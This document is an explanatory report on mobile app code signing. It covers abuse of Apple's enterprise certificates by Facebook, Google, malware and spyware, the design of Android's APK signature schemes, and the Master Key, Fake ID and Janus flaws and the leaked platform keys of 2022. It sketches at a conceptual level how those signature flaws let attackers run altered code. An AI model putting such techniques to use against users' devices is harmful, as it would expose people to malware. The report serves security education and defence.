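1. **Enrolment.** The company applies and pays $299 a year. Apple requires at least 100 employees and a system that lets only employees download the apps. It interviews the applicant and can refuse at its sole discretion.
2. **Signing.** The company signs the app with its enterprise certificate, which lasts up to three years. Apple does not review the app.
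3. **Provisioning profile.** The company includes a file that permits its in-house apps to run. The phone checks the profile's signature and whether the app meets the profile's criteria, as Apple's *Inside Code Signing* explains. App Store apps need no profile because the store makes these checks itself and then re-signs the app. An in-house profile expires after 12 months, and the app stops opening unless the company has supplied a new one.
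4. **Trust.** If the company installs the app through software that manages its phones, the phones trust it automatically. A driver who installs it from the company's website has to approve the company in Settings and, since iOS 18, restart the phone. Apple's *Install custom enterprise apps on iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* adds that the driver can then open other apps from the same company immediately.
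5. **Online check.** When the driver first opens the app, the phone asks Apple whether the certificate is still valid. The app will not run without a positive answer.

None of these steps establishes that the phone's owner works for the company. Apple relies on the company to keep its promise.

Apple can revoke the certificate later, but the app may not stop working immediately. According to Apple's deployment guide, the phone stores the result of the online certificate check for three to seven days. It checks again only after that result has expired and the phone has restarted. For example, if a user first opens the app on Monday and Apple revokes the certificate on Tuesday, the app will still work three weeks later if the phone hasn't been restarted.

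### The Facebook Research app

In 2013 Facebook began offering Onavo Protect, a VPN app that sent a phone's internet traffic through Facebook's servers. Facebook used the app to learn how people used competing services, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group. Apple forced Onavo off the App Store in 2018.

Facebook also distributed a similar app, Facebook Research, with its enterprise certificate. It paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install the app, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019). The EFF describes the app as a successor to Onavo, but MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* dates the payments to 2016, before the ban. Will Strafach, a security researcher who examined the app, found that it was Onavo's code with a different interface. Santa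 Clara University's *The Root of the Problem* reports that the developers had kept the "ONV" prefix in the code.

Participants also had to install a root certificate from Facebook, separate from the enterprise certificate. It made Facebook a root of trust for the phone's encrypted connections. A VPN operator can normally see which sites a phone contacts but not the contents of encrypted traffic. With the root certificate, Facebook could impersonate a bank's server to the phone, read what the user sent and pass it on to the bank. The sign-up page of one of Facebook's partners disclosed that the app would sometimes collect information even when it was encrypted.

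The news site TechCrunch exposed the programme in late January 2019. Facebook denied breaking Apple's rules. It said that there was nothing secret about the app, that fewer than 5% of participants were teenagers and that all of them had signed parental consent forms.

On Wednesday 30 January Apple revoked the certificate. This stopped Facebook Research and also Facebook's internal apps, which used the same certificate. Daily Monitor's *Who has the power in an app dispute?* reports that Facebook's 35,000 workers lost access to the internal apps. Many could not see their calendars, find colleagues on the campus map or check the shuttle timetable. Test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger also failed, and a memo reported by MobileSyrup (2019) told staff to download the public versions, which still worked because they came through the App Store.

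Apple restored Facebook's access late on Thursday, and Facebook said it was still getting its internal apps running again. According to iDrop News' *Facebook Unrepentant as Apple Restores Its Enterprise Certification*, Facebook's Pedro Canahuati wrote in an internal memo that "Apple's view is that we violated their terms" and that Facebook would not intentionally put its relationship with Apple at risk.

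The reports describe apps failing on the day of the revocation, sooner than Apple's current guide suggests. Either phones checked certificates more often in 2019 or Apple had a quicker way to block the apps.

### Google's certificate

Google had used its enterprise certificate to distribute Screenwise Meter, an app that gave people gift cards in return for monitoring how they used their phones. After TechCrunch reported on it, Google withdrew the iOS app and apologised. Apple still revoked Google's certificate on Thursday.

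Early versions of Google Maps, Hangouts and Gmail and staff apps for transport and the campus café stopped working, according to VentureBeat's *Google is working with Apple to restore internal iOS apps* (2019). Apple restored Google's certificate after about five hours (AppleInsider's *Apple restores Google enterprise developer certificate after five-hour ban*).

### Why one revocation stopped so many apps

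On the Mac, Apple can revoke the notarization ticket for one version of one app. It issues no such tickets for in-house iPhone apps because it does not scan them. In its guide, Apple describes revoking the certificate instead, and warns members that this invalidates every app they have signed with it. Apple recommends revocation only as a last resort, when a member has lost the private key or thinks someone has compromised the certificate.

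Members can have two certificates active at once, so they can move their apps to the new one before the old one expires. If Facebook had signed Facebook Research with one certificate and its staff apps with the other, Apple could have revoked the first without disabling the staff apps.

But Apple may have wanted the penalty to be broad. Apple said that any developer who used enterprise certificates to distribute apps to consumers "will have their certificates revoked", and the EFF says Facebook was briefly expelled from the whole programme. Google had already withdrawn its app, so revoking its certificate mainly affected apps that nobody had objected to.

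A broad penalty makes some sense when Apple cannot see what its members distribute and depends on them to obey the contract. A company that relies on in-house apps for its calendars and shuttle buses has a lot to lose by breaking that contract. But the penalty falls largely on employees who had nothing to do with the violation, and it does little to deter a front company, which has no such apps to lose.

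The penalty also comes late. If MacRumors' date is right, Facebook had been paying people to install the app for at least two years before Apple acted, and Apple acted only after journalists exposed the practice.

### Privacy enforcement or a show of power?

Apple said it revoked Facebook's certificate "to protect our users and their data", and that Facebook had clearly broken an agreement that limited the programme to apps used within an organisation.

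Gruber (2019), who writes about Apple on his website Daring Fireball, agreed. He was responding to arguments in Facebook's favour that Casey Newton had collected for The Verge. One was that the participants had consented, and Gruber answered that governments regulate payday lenders even though borrowers agree to the interest. Another was that the payments made participants contractors, and so arguably part of the company. Gruber dismissed this, writing that everybody knew Apple's enterprise programme did not permit this kind of distribution. He saw the incident as an example of the advantages of Apple's control over iPhone apps.

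Kevin Roose of the New York Times found Apple's decision hard to fault but was troubled that Apple could punish a competitor on its own authority. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple's Slightly Uncomfortable Power of Good*, he compared this to McDonald's closing Burger King restaurants for health violations, with little explanation and no appeal. The EFF accepted that Facebook and Google had broken the rules but objected that Apple could ban an app for almost a billion users. It wanted legislators to limit data collection so that people's privacy would not depend on disputes between companies.

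Apple's critics and defenders mostly agree about what Facebook did but disagree about who should be able to stop it. Apple's treatment of Google is some evidence that it was enforcing a rule and not just attacking a company it disliked, since Google pays Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine on iPhones. But the way the dispute ended supports the critics. Meyer (2019), in *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*, noted that Apple had briefly looked like the most effective privacy regulator in the United States, but he could not establish why Apple had restored the certificates, a decision that a public regulator would normally have to explain.

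### Malware, pirated apps and spyware

Criminals were using enterprise certificates years before the Facebook case. *WireLurker*, a 2014 report by Xiao for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the first known malware to use one against iPhones that were not "jailbroken", meaning that Apple's restrictions had not been removed. Attackers added WireLurker to 467 pirated Mac apps on a Chinese download site, where people downloaded them 356,104 times. The malware then waited for the user to connect an iPhone by USB.

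On jailbroken phones, WireLurker stole contacts and replaced apps with malicious copies. Only its third version could install anything on phones that weren't jailbroken, and it installed a legitimate app with an enterprise signature, according to Dark Reading's *WireLurker*. Trend Micro's *Wirelurker Malware Can Enter Non-Jailbroken Devices Too* reports no malicious behaviour from the apps on those phones and says that Apple revoked the stolen certificate. WireLurker therefore did little harm to phones that weren't jailbroken, but it showed that attackers could install an app on them without the App Store.

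Palo Alto Networks described the YiSpecter malware in 2015. It mainly affected users in mainland China and Taiwan, and its developers signed it with three enterprise certificates, each in the name of a different Chinese company. Many victims saw a pop-up offering a video player while they browsed ordinary news sites, apparently inserted by their internet providers. The attackers also paid distributors about $0.30 to $0.40 for each phone they installed the app on.

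The video player installed a hidden component, which installed two more. The user saw no warning about those two, because the attackers had signed all three components with one certificate, which the user had already accepted. YiSpecter could then replace apps, show full-screen advertisements and reinstall itself if the user deleted the visible part. It did this with private iOS functions that Apple reserves for its own apps. App Review normally rejects apps that use these functions, although Palo Alto Networks notes that more than 100 had passed.

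In February 2019, soon after the Facebook case, Reuters' *Software pirates use Apple tech to put hacked apps on iPhones* reported that the distributors TutuApp, Panda Helper, AppValley and TweakBox were using enterprise certificates to offer altered versions of popular apps, including Spotify, Minecraft and Pokémon Go. Users could listen to music without advertisements or avoid fees in games, which cost Apple and the developers revenue. Reuters adds that Apple could not track the distribution of the certificates in real time. PhoneArena's *More 'Enterprise' trouble for Apple* reported that pornographic and gambling apps had also reached iPhones through enterprise certificates.

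These apps attracted users who wanted something the App Store didn't offer, whereas commercial spyware has to trick its targets into installing it. In 2019 the security company Lookout described an iPhone version of the spyware Exodus, which targets downloaded from websites that imitated mobile phone companies in Italy and Turkmenistan. In 2022 Google's Threat Analysis Group described the iPhone version of Hermit, spyware from the Italian company RCS Lab. Its distributors sent targets a link to an app signed with an enterprise certificate. Google believed that in some cases they first got the target's internet provider to cut off mobile data, then presented the app as a way to restore it.

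### What Apple has tightened

Apple first made it harder for users to trust an enterprise app. Before iOS 9, released in 2015, a user who opened one saw a warning and could tap "Continue". Since then, the user has had to find and approve the developer in Settings. With iOS 18, Apple added a required restart. Both changes give users more time to notice that something is wrong, and neither affects companies that install their apps through management software.

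Apple has also become stricter about membership. According to Appaloosa's *Apple Developer Program*, a guide from a company that helps businesses distribute apps, the stricter admission rules, including the 100-employee minimum and the interview, date from 2019. Apple now re-verifies members when they renew and asks about their software and how they distribute it. It also requires them to pass a "continuous evaluation process", but its programme page does not explain what this involves.

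These rules should make it harder for a small front company to get a certificate. They would not have excluded Facebook, which had far more than 100 employees and a genuine need for internal apps. The restart probably wouldn't have discouraged Facebook's participants either, since they were willing to install a root certificate for $20 a month.

The iOS 18 change also causes problems for honest companies. Perfecto's *Maintain trust for enterprise‑signed iOS apps*, documentation from an app-testing service, warns that the change can put the service's phones into an error state. Perfecto's customers have to keep an extra "certificate keeper" app on the phones, signed with the same certificate as the apps they want to test. This presumably works because an iPhone trusts a developer until someone deletes the last of that developer's apps.

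If a company leaves the enterprise programme, its apps keep running for 90 days after its membership expires. To replace them through Apple's ordinary developer programme, the company has to rebuild each app under a new identifier and submit it for review. Employees then have to install the new app and sign in again, because Apple provides no way to transfer the old app's data.

Some companies cannot join the program. In *Apple Developer Enterprise Program Enrollment*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one applicant writes that it wanted to distribute apps only to its own employees. The applicant says Apple rejected the application without a specific reason and did not respond to several requests for help.

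## How Android verifies app packages, and three flaws in the check

Android refuses to install unsigned apps, but developers don't need permission to sign them. They can create their own certificates, and Android does not check these with a certificate authority (CA), according to the Android Open Source Project, which publishes the system's source code and documentation. A certificate's creator can therefore put any name in it.

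The signature mainly protects updates. Suppose a customer has installed a bank's app, which the bank signed with its key. When an update arrives, the phone checks whether it was signed with the same key. If it was, the update replaces the installed version and inherits its permissions, as the mobile security company Guardsquare explains in *Janus Vulnerability CVE-2017-13156 in Android* (2017). A forger can put the bank's name in a certificate but can't sign with the bank's key, so the phone rejects a forged update.

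This protection begins only after the first installation. If someone who has never had the bank's app installs the forger's copy, the phone has no earlier key to compare with the forger's. An Android signature shows that two versions came from the holder of the same key, but it doesn't identify the holder. Google separately requires developers to verify their identity, a requirement it will extend in 2027, according to *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027*, on the Android Developers' Blog.

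Android also uses signatures to decide what apps may share. It normally runs each app under a separate user ID, which keeps the app out of other apps' data. Two apps signed with the same key can ask to share an ID, and an app can reserve a permission for other apps signed with its key. This makes a phone maker's key especially valuable to a thief, and several such keys have leaked.

### Six versions of the signature

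An APK, the package file for an Android app, is a ZIP archive. Google has changed how developers sign it several times:

| Scheme | First Android version | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | The original release | A signed list of the files in the package |
| v2 | 7.0 | A signature over the whole package |
| v3 | 9 | A way to change the signing key |
| v4 | 11 | Verification while the package is still downloading |
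| v3.1 | 13 | Key changes that apply only to newer Android versions |
| v3.2 | 17 | A second signature that should resist quantum computers |

With v1, the package contains a manifest that lists every file and its hash. A second file contains hashes of the manifest, and a third contains the developer's signature over the second. The phone checks this chain from the signature to the individual files. It rejects the package if any hash is wrong or if any file is missing from the manifest.

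The v1 scheme protects the contents of the files, but not all of the ZIP archive's information about where each file starts and how to unpack it. The phone has to process this unverified data and decompress every file before it can finish the check, which takes time and gives attackers more opportunities to exploit a bug.

### How v2 covers the whole package

The v2 scheme treats the package as one long sequence of bytes. A file can't easily contain a hash of itself, so the developer's signing tool puts the signature in a separate "signing block" and leaves that block out of the hash. The block sits between the app's files and the central directory, which is the archive's table of contents. A short end record after the directory gives the directory's position.

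The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v2* specifies how to calculate the package's hash, or digest. Suppose the app's files take up 2.5 MB, the central directory 2,000 bytes and the end record 22 bytes.

1. **Chunk.** The signing tool splits each of the three parts into chunks of at most 1 MB (1,048,576 bytes). The files give two full chunks and one of 524,288 bytes. The directory and the end record give one chunk each, which makes five in all.
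2. **Prefix.** In front of each chunk, the tool puts the byte a5 and the chunk's length as a four-byte number, with the smallest part first. The half-size chunk gets the prefix a5 00 00 08 00, and the end record gets a5 16 00 00 00.
3. **Hash.** The tool hashes each chunk together with its prefix. With SHA-256, this gives five digests of 32 bytes.
4. **Combine.** The tool joins the five digests in order, which makes 160 bytes, and puts 5a 05 00 00 00 in front. The 5a marks this as the top level and the 05 is the number of chunks. The SHA-256 hash of these 165 bytes is the digest of the package.

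If an attacker changes one byte of the app, the digest of the chunk containing that byte changes, and so does the final digest. Splitting the app into chunks lets a phone with several processor cores hash them at the same time. The different prefixes presumably stop anyone from passing off a list of digests as a chunk, or the reverse.

The end record needs special treatment because it stores the directory's position, which changes during signing. If the directory starts at byte 2,621,440, right after the files, inserting a 4,096-byte signing block between them moves the directory to byte 2,625,536. The tool must then update the end record, which would alter the digest, so the scheme hashes the record as if it still contained the old number, which is now the position of the signing block.

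The tool puts the digest and the developer's certificate in a record and signs that record. To verify the package, a phone checks the record's signature, then recalculates the digest and compares it with the one in the record. If the digests don't match, the phone must reject the package and may not try v1 instead.

The signature does not cover some bytes in the signing block, so that others can add to the block later. Guardsquare (2018) notes that Google Play uses this space to add its own signature after the developer has signed.

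### Removing the newer signature

Versions of Android before 7.0 can verify only v1 signatures, so developers who want to support them sign with both v1 and v2. An attacker might try to delete the v2 signature from such a package and then alter something v1 does not protect.

To prevent this, the signing tool lists the newer schemes it used in a note in the v1 signature's files. If a phone with Android 7.0 or later finds the note but no v2 signature, it rejects the package. The attacker can't remove the note because the v1 signature covers it. A Linux kernel in permissive mode has no such protection for its modules.

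The v2 record also lists the signature algorithms the developer used, so an attacker can't remove a strong signature and leave a weaker one. A phone with Android 6.0 ignores both v2 and the note, so it has only the protection of v1.

### Changing the key

If Android accepts only updates signed with the installed app's key, a developer can never replace that key. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3* describes the solution introduced in Android 9. The developer signs the new certificate with the old key and includes this proof in the update.

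The proofs form a chain, so if a developer has moved from key A to B and later to C, a phone with a version signed with A can update directly to one signed with C. The phone checks that A signed B's certificate and that B signed C's. The developer can also specify what the old keys may still be used for, such as letting apps signed with them obtain permissions that the developer's app reserves for apps with the same key.

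A developer who has lost key A can't use this method, because only A can sign the certificate for B. It is more useful if A was stolen, but the developer has to be quick. A thief with a copy of A can create a chain from A to his own key, and any phone that still has the old version will accept it. Once a phone has installed the developer's update under B, it rejects the thief's chain because B isn't in it.

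According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1*, when a developer changes an app's signing key, the new key now applies by default only to phones with Android 13 or later, and older phones continue to use the original key. This avoids bugs in how earlier versions handled key changes. Before Android 12, for example, a phone could not undo a faulty update that had changed the key unless the developer let the old key sign updates again, which defeated the purpose of changing it. But by default, a stolen original key still works against phones with Android 12 or earlier. Developers worried about this can apply the change to all phones with Android 9 or later.

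### Verification during a download

A phone needs the entire package to calculate a v2 digest, which delays a large game that could otherwise start before it has fully downloaded. The v4 scheme therefore uses a hash tree, which hashes small blocks of the package and combines those hashes in stages into a single hash, called the root. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v4* specifies 4,096-byte blocks and SHA-256.

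A game of 1 GB has 262,144 such blocks. Each block's hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in a block, and all of them fit in 2,048 blocks. The hashes of those 2,048 blocks fit in 16 blocks, and the hashes of those 16 fit in one. The hash of that last block is the root, which the developer signs. To verify a block of the game, the phone needs only that block and one block of hashes from each of the three levels.

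The v4 signature comes in a separate file. The package must also have a v2 or v3 signature, and the v4 file repeats that signature's digest so that the phone can check that the two digests match.

### Post-quantum signatures in Android 17

Android 17 reached Google's Pixel phones on 16 June 2026, according to Droid Life's *Android 17 Update Just Went Live on Your Pixel Phone* (2026). It added post-quantum signatures for apps, because a powerful enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public one. The new signatures use ML-DSA, a newer algorithm from the US standards institute NIST that should withstand such a computer.

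The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* requires exactly two signatures, one from a classical algorithm such as RSA and one from ML-DSA. The phone rejects the package unless both are valid. An attacker would have to break both algorithms, so users remain protected if someone finds a weakness in ML-DSA, which has had much less use than RSA.

To move an existing app to v3.2, the developer creates two new keys and uses the old one to authorize both. The developer can't reuse the old key as the classical half of the pair. From then on, the developer needs both new keys to authorize any further key change, so an attacker who has broken only one of them can't move the app to a key of his own.

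The protection is incomplete for now. Phones with Android 16 or earlier skip the new signatures and rely on the old key, so a quantum computer could still forge updates for them. For Android 17, the project's documentation recommends that developers initially let the old key sign updates again in case something goes wrong, and withdraw this permission once the new signatures have proved reliable. Until then, someone who breaks the old key can get around the new ones.

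The older signature blocks contain a note, similar to the one in v1, specifying which Android versions must find a v3.2 signature. If an attacker strips the v3.2 signature, a phone running one of those versions rejects the app.

### Master Key

In February 2013 the security company Bluebox told Google about a flaw that let an attacker change an app without invalidating its v1 signature. Bluebox's chief technology officer, Jeff Forristal, called the flaw a "master key". NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail* lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected.

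The mistake concerned archives that contain two files with the same name. Edge (2013), in *Subverting Android package verification*, explains that Android's verifier used the last of the two and the app used the first. An attacker could exploit this in three steps:

1. Take a genuine signed app and leave all its files in place.
2. Insert a malicious file with the same name as one of the app's own files, ahead of the original.
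3. Persuade someone to install the result. The verifier hashes the original file and finds that it matches the manifest. The phone then runs the malicious one.

Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, showed that verification fails immediately if someone edits a file in a signed package. But the manifest did not help against the duplicate, because it listed the duplicate's name.

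An app altered in this way could do only what the original had permission to do. Edge considered preinstalled apps the most dangerous targets, because they have more privileges than other apps and an attacker could use one to take over the device.

A four-line patch fixed the flaw. Google had it ready on 18 February 2013, according to *APK duplicate file* (2013), an entry in a database of Android vulnerabilities. But the patch could protect a phone only after the phone's maker sent it out, and when Edge wrote on 10 July, the Samsung Galaxy S4 was the only model reported to have received it. By then someone had published a working demonstration of the attack. Researchers also found more bugs of the same kind. *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug* (saurik, 2013) describes one of them.

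Google could act faster in its own store, Google Play, where it blocked apps with duplicate file names. It said it had found none there when the blocking began. Infosec Institute's *Android Master Key Vulnerability* reports that researchers at Symantec, a security company, found that attackers had used the flaw to distribute altered copies of popular games on other download sites. It does not say how many people installed them.

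### Fake ID

Forristal presented another flaw, Fake ID, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014. Android failed to check the chain of certificates that came with a package. This flaw had nothing to do with the package's contents.

Most apps have a self-signed certificate and no chain. Android recognised some companies' software by the company's certificate and gave it special privileges. Adobe's Flash plug-in, for instance, could run inside other apps. An app could present a certificate that named one of these companies as its issuer, and attach the company's own certificate as the next link in the chain. Android compared the names in the two certificates but did not check whether the company had signed the first one.

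An attacker could therefore create a certificate that named Adobe as its issuer and attach Adobe's real certificate, which anyone could copy from an Adobe app. Android then gave the attacker's app Adobe's privileges. The attacker needed only his own private key. The flaw dated back to Android 2.1, and Google sent phone makers a fix before Forristal's talk.

Google looked for apps that used the flaw and found few, according to its figures for 2014, quoted in Dark Reading's *Google: Less Than 1% Of Androids Have Potentially Harmful App Installed*. Google blocked one such app on Google Play. Outside the store, Verify Apps, its scanner for installed apps, found 258, which together made up fewer than one in a million of the installations it checked.

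These numbers cover only phones that use Google's services. In its Android security report for 2014, Google estimates that China may have several hundred million Android devices, most of them without those services, and that only 14 million Chinese-language devices had used Verify Apps in a week. Google also cautions that a lack of observed attacks does not prove that none occurred. Widespread abuse seems unlikely on the phones Google could see, but the numbers provide little evidence about the others.

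### Janus

The 2017 flaw, CVE-2017-13156, is called Janus, after the Roman god with two faces. Eric Lafortune of Guardsquare found that one file could be both a valid APK and a valid DEX file, the format for an Android app's program code.

This is possible because software reads the two formats from different ends. A ZIP archive, and therefore an APK, can have extra bytes before its contents, while a DEX file can have them after. An attacker could put a malicious DEX file in front of a genuine signed app.

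The phone treated this file as an APK when verifying it. The v1 signature covered only the files in the archive, which were intact, so the phone accepted the package as an update to the genuine app. To run the app, Android checked the file's first few bytes to find out its type. These were the beginning of a DEX file, so Android ran the malicious code instead of the app's.

Guardsquare lists Android 5.0 and later as affected by Janus. Trend Micro's *Janus Android App Signature Bypass Allows Attackers Modify Legitimate Apps* gives the range as 5.1.1 to 8.0 and estimates that about 74% of Android devices ran one of these versions. An app with a v2 signature was safe on Android 7.0 or later, because v2 also covers the extra bytes, but it was still vulnerable on Android 6.0. An app with only a v1 signature was vulnerable on every affected version.

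Guardsquare reported the flaw on 31 July 2017. Google gave phone makers a patch in November and disclosed the flaw in its December security bulletin. Threatpost's *Android Flaw Allows Attackers to Poison Signed Apps with Malicious Code* reports that the bulletin also contained the fix.

At that point, Guardsquare had seen no attacks. Trend Micro then found at least one app that used the flaw, and Security Boulevard's *Attackers Exploit Android Application Package Flaw to Hide Malware* (2017) reported the same month that attackers had begun using it. The app Trend Micro found used the double format to hide its code from security products, which presumably examined the APK and missed the DEX file in front. It did not pose as an update to someone else's software. A malicious update that took over a banking app would have been more serious and was possible, but neither company reports having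 seen one.

### Why the bytes verified must be the bytes run

In both Master Key and Janus, the cryptography worked, but the phone ran different bytes from the ones it had verified. A reader commenting on Edge's article about Master Key described the problem as "what is being used is not what is signed".

The comment also suggests a solution. The phone could take out the files it has verified, discard the original archive and build a new one from those files alone. Anything that the signature did not cover would disappear with the old archive. Google chose a different solution with v2, which covers the archive as it stands, so an attacker can't add anything outside the signing block without invalidating the signature. (Google had not designed v2 in response to Janus, which became public later.)

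Fake ID differs slightly because the unverified data was in a certificate. But here too, Android acted on the attacker's statement about who had issued the certificate without checking it.

Guardsquare blames the two ZIP-related flaws on redundancy in the format, and advises designers to avoid formats that give the same information twice. Such redundancy can let two programs read the same file differently. A signature over the whole file stops outsiders from turning someone else's app into such a file, but a malicious developer can still create and sign one, because the signature fixes the bytes and not how software interprets them. A malware scanner could then examine one version of the app while the phone runs another, unless both read the file in the same way.

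### Play App Signing

All of these schemes depend on someone keeping the private key safe. Under Play App Signing, Google keeps the key in its own cloud service. The developer uploads the app to Google Play, and Google uses the key to sign the copies that users install.

The security argument for letting Google hold signing keys is strong, especially for small developers. Someone who keeps a signing key on a laptop can lose it when the disk fails, and then can't update the app or move to a new key. A thief who copies the key can sign malicious updates. Google has far more resources to protect keys than most developers do.

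Google can also replace keys for many apps at once. Its *Security for the Quantum Era* (2026) says that Google Play will generate ML-DSA keys for new apps, and for existing apps whose developers opt in. Google Play will also prompt developers to upgrade their keys at least every two years. According to Google's Android Developers documentation site, developers who keep their own keys must create both new keys themselves and use updated tools to make the change.

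The objection is that whoever holds the key can sign an update. Google could alter an app, and phones would accept it as the developer's. A rogue employee or an intruder with access to Google's signing system could do the same, and a government might order Google to do it. If an altered version of an encrypted messenger went to a single journalist, the developer would probably never see that copy.

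According to the Android Open Source Project, app signing on Google Play lets developers know "their app is provided, unmodified, to the Android device". The signature can prove this when the developer holds the only key, but with Play App Signing the developer has to trust Google that the app is unmodified. *Security for the Quantum Era* does not address this objection.

The additional risk is small for most people, because their phones run Google's services and they already trust Google with a great deal. It is larger for people who avoid those services but install a copy of an app that Google has signed.

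Play App Signing can also tie users to the store. If Google generated the key and the developer has no copy, the developer can't sign an update for the same app in another store. A user who wants to switch stores has to uninstall the app first and may lose its data. Google says developers will later be able to choose their own keys for the hybrid signatures and give them to Google Play. A developer who does so could sign for other stores too, but Google would also have the keys and could still sign an altered app.

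## Phone makers' leaked signing keys in 2022

The maker of an Android phone holds the phone's most powerful signing key and uses it to sign the core of the operating system. In late 2022 Google disclosed that such keys from Samsung, LG and other companies had leaked, and that someone had signed malware with them. The malware's signatures were genuine, so the incident did not involve a flaw in Android's signature check.

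### What a platform certificate unlocks

Every Android system contains a package called "android", which the phone's maker signs with its platform certificate. flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, a blog post quoting Google's disclosure, explains that this package runs under the user ID android.uid.system and holds system permissions, including access to users' data. Any other app signed with the same certificate can request the same user ID and get the same access.

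An app with this signature can also get permissions that Android reserves for the system, without asking the user. A third use for a stolen key is to replace an app already on the phone. The technology news site 9to5Google reported that Samsung had signed its Bixby assistant with a leaked key on at least some phones. An attacker could add malware to Bixby and sign the altered app with that key, and those phones would accept it as an update.

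A thief could not use a leaked platform key to send out a malicious version of Android, because phone makers sign updates to the whole operating system with a different key. The thief had to get someone to install an app. That app had system privileges only on phones whose operating system had the same signer, so an app signed with Samsung's key got no special access to an LG phone.

### Ten certificates and ten malicious apps

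Łukasz Siewierski, a malware analyst at Google, reported the leak through the Android Partner Vulnerability Initiative, Google's programme for security problems in other companies' Android devices. He filed the report on 11 November 2022 and Google published it on 30 November, according to *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022), an analysis by the security company Rapid7. The report listed ten platform certificates and the hashes of malicious apps signed with them.

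Google did not name the companies. Others identified some of them through VirusTotal, which had copies of the apps and often shows who owns a certificate. 9to5Google listed Samsung, LG, the chip maker MediaTek, Revoview, and Szroco, which makes Walmart's Onn tablets. The owners of some certificates remained unidentified.

The malware was fairly ordinary. SC Media's *Malware apps signed with Android platform certificates* lists programs that steal information, programs that download other malware, adware called HiddenAds, and Metasploit, a toolkit used by both security testers and criminals. Rapid7 examined the apps briefly and described them as adware. It had expected a government to hold keys this valuable, and a government would be unlikely to use them for adware, so Rapid7 suggested that the keys may have been widely available.

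That inference is reasonable for the people who signed these ten apps, but weaker for anyone else who had the keys, because a careful spy's malware is less likely to end up on VirusTotal. Rapid7's Erick Galinkin said in IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones* (2023) that nobody could know whether the ten certificates were the whole leak or "just the tip of the iceberg".

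It was also unclear how the keys got out. Cimpanu (2022), in *Samsung, MediaTek, and other Android platform certs were leaked*, wrote that intruders might have taken them from the companies' systems or insiders might have leaked them. Google asked the companies to investigate.

At least one key had probably leaked years earlier, because VirusTotal first scanned some of the apps in 2016. An APK contains its own signature, so a file with the same hash must have had the same signature then. Someone was therefore already signing malware with a phone maker's key six years before the disclosure. The scan dates do not show how many phones the malware reached in that time.

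### What the makers did about it

Google's report said all affected parties "have taken remediation measures to minimize the user impact". A Google spokesperson added that the makers had acted promptly once Google told them. But 9to5Google searched APKMirror, an archive of Android apps, and found that Samsung had signed apps with a leaked key within the previous few days. *Samsung, LG, Mediatek certificates compromised to sign Android malware*, a BleepingComputer article reposted on a security forum, also reported that Samsung was still using leaked certificates.

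Google's statement can still be true, because a company can reduce the effect on users without replacing its key. But Google had recommended replacing the keys, and phone owners could not tell from its statement which companies had done so.

According to Android Central's *Leaked Android certificates left millions of smartphones vulnerable to malware*, Samsung said it had issued updates since 2016 and knew of no security incidents involving "this potential vulnerability". If the updates concerned this leak, Samsung had known about it for six years and was still signing apps with the key. The claim about incidents is hard to reconcile with the existence of malware signed with Samsung's key, unless Samsung meant that it knew of no harm to customers.

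Sources disagree about how much warning the makers had before publication. 9to5Google dates the original report to May 2022, which would have given them six months. Rapid7 and flyingpenguin date it to 11 November, less than three weeks before publication.

Google added detection for the malware to its Build Test Suite, which scans system images, so that it could catch infected systems before phone makers shipped them. It also added detection to Play Protect, its malware scanner for phones. Google had no indication that any of the malware had been on Google Play.

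Both defences work by recognising something known to be bad. A phone that trusted the leaked key before the disclosure still trusted it afterwards, so a new malicious app signed with that key would have system access unless Play Protect recognised it. Phones without Google's services do not have Play Protect.

### Why a platform key is hard to replace

Suppose a phone maker has signed its system and 60 preinstalled apps with key A, then learns that A has leaked. It creates a new key, B. The change is easy for phones it has not yet built, because it can sign everything with B from the start.

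For phones already sold, the maker has to re-sign the system and the apps and send them out together as a system update. It can do this safely because system updates have their own key, which did not leak. Apps that share a user ID must have matching signers, so the maker cannot move them to the new key one at a time over several months. Any of those apps supplied by another company need new signatures too.

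The maker also updates many of the 60 apps separately, through an app store. Some owners will not have installed the system update, and their phones, which still have the old version of an app, will reject a new one signed only with B. The maker can publish two versions of each app, or it can use key rotation, which uses A to certify B but works only on Android 9 or later. Difficulties like these may explain why Samsung kept using its leaked key, although Samsung did not give that reason.

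Google therefore advised phone makers to sign as few apps as possible with the platform certificate, which would "significantly lower the cost" of replacing it after another leak. Signing fewer apps this way would also leave attackers fewer preinstalled apps to replace.

Even a well-managed rotation leaves gaps. It protects a phone only after the owner installs the update, and a phone that no longer gets updates will trust A for as long as the phone is in use. No certificate authority issued A's certificate, so none can revoke it. If the maker lets A keep some privileges so that older apps continue to work, the thief keeps them too. And if nobody has found out how A leaked, B may leak in the same way.

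*Principles for secure software distribution*, a blog post by Chainguard, which sells software security products, argues for designing systems on the assumption that signing keys will leak. One of its proposals is a public log of every signature on an Android app. Phones would reject any app whose signature was not in the log, so a thief would have to publish each use of a stolen key, and the maker could compare the log with its own list of releases. The log would also have shown how many apps the thieves had signed and since when, which the 2022 disclosure did not. A log for Android software already existed, but few people used it.

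### What Android 15 changed

Android 15, released in 2024, limited what an app can do with a platform signature alone. An app that did not come with the phone can now join a system user ID only if the phone's maker has put it on an allow list, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist*. Android refuses to install an unlisted app that tries to join one. The project's *Signature permission allowlist* describes a similar rule for system permissions. Under that rule, an unlisted app can still be installed, but Android treats its requests for those permissions as if it did not have the platform signature.

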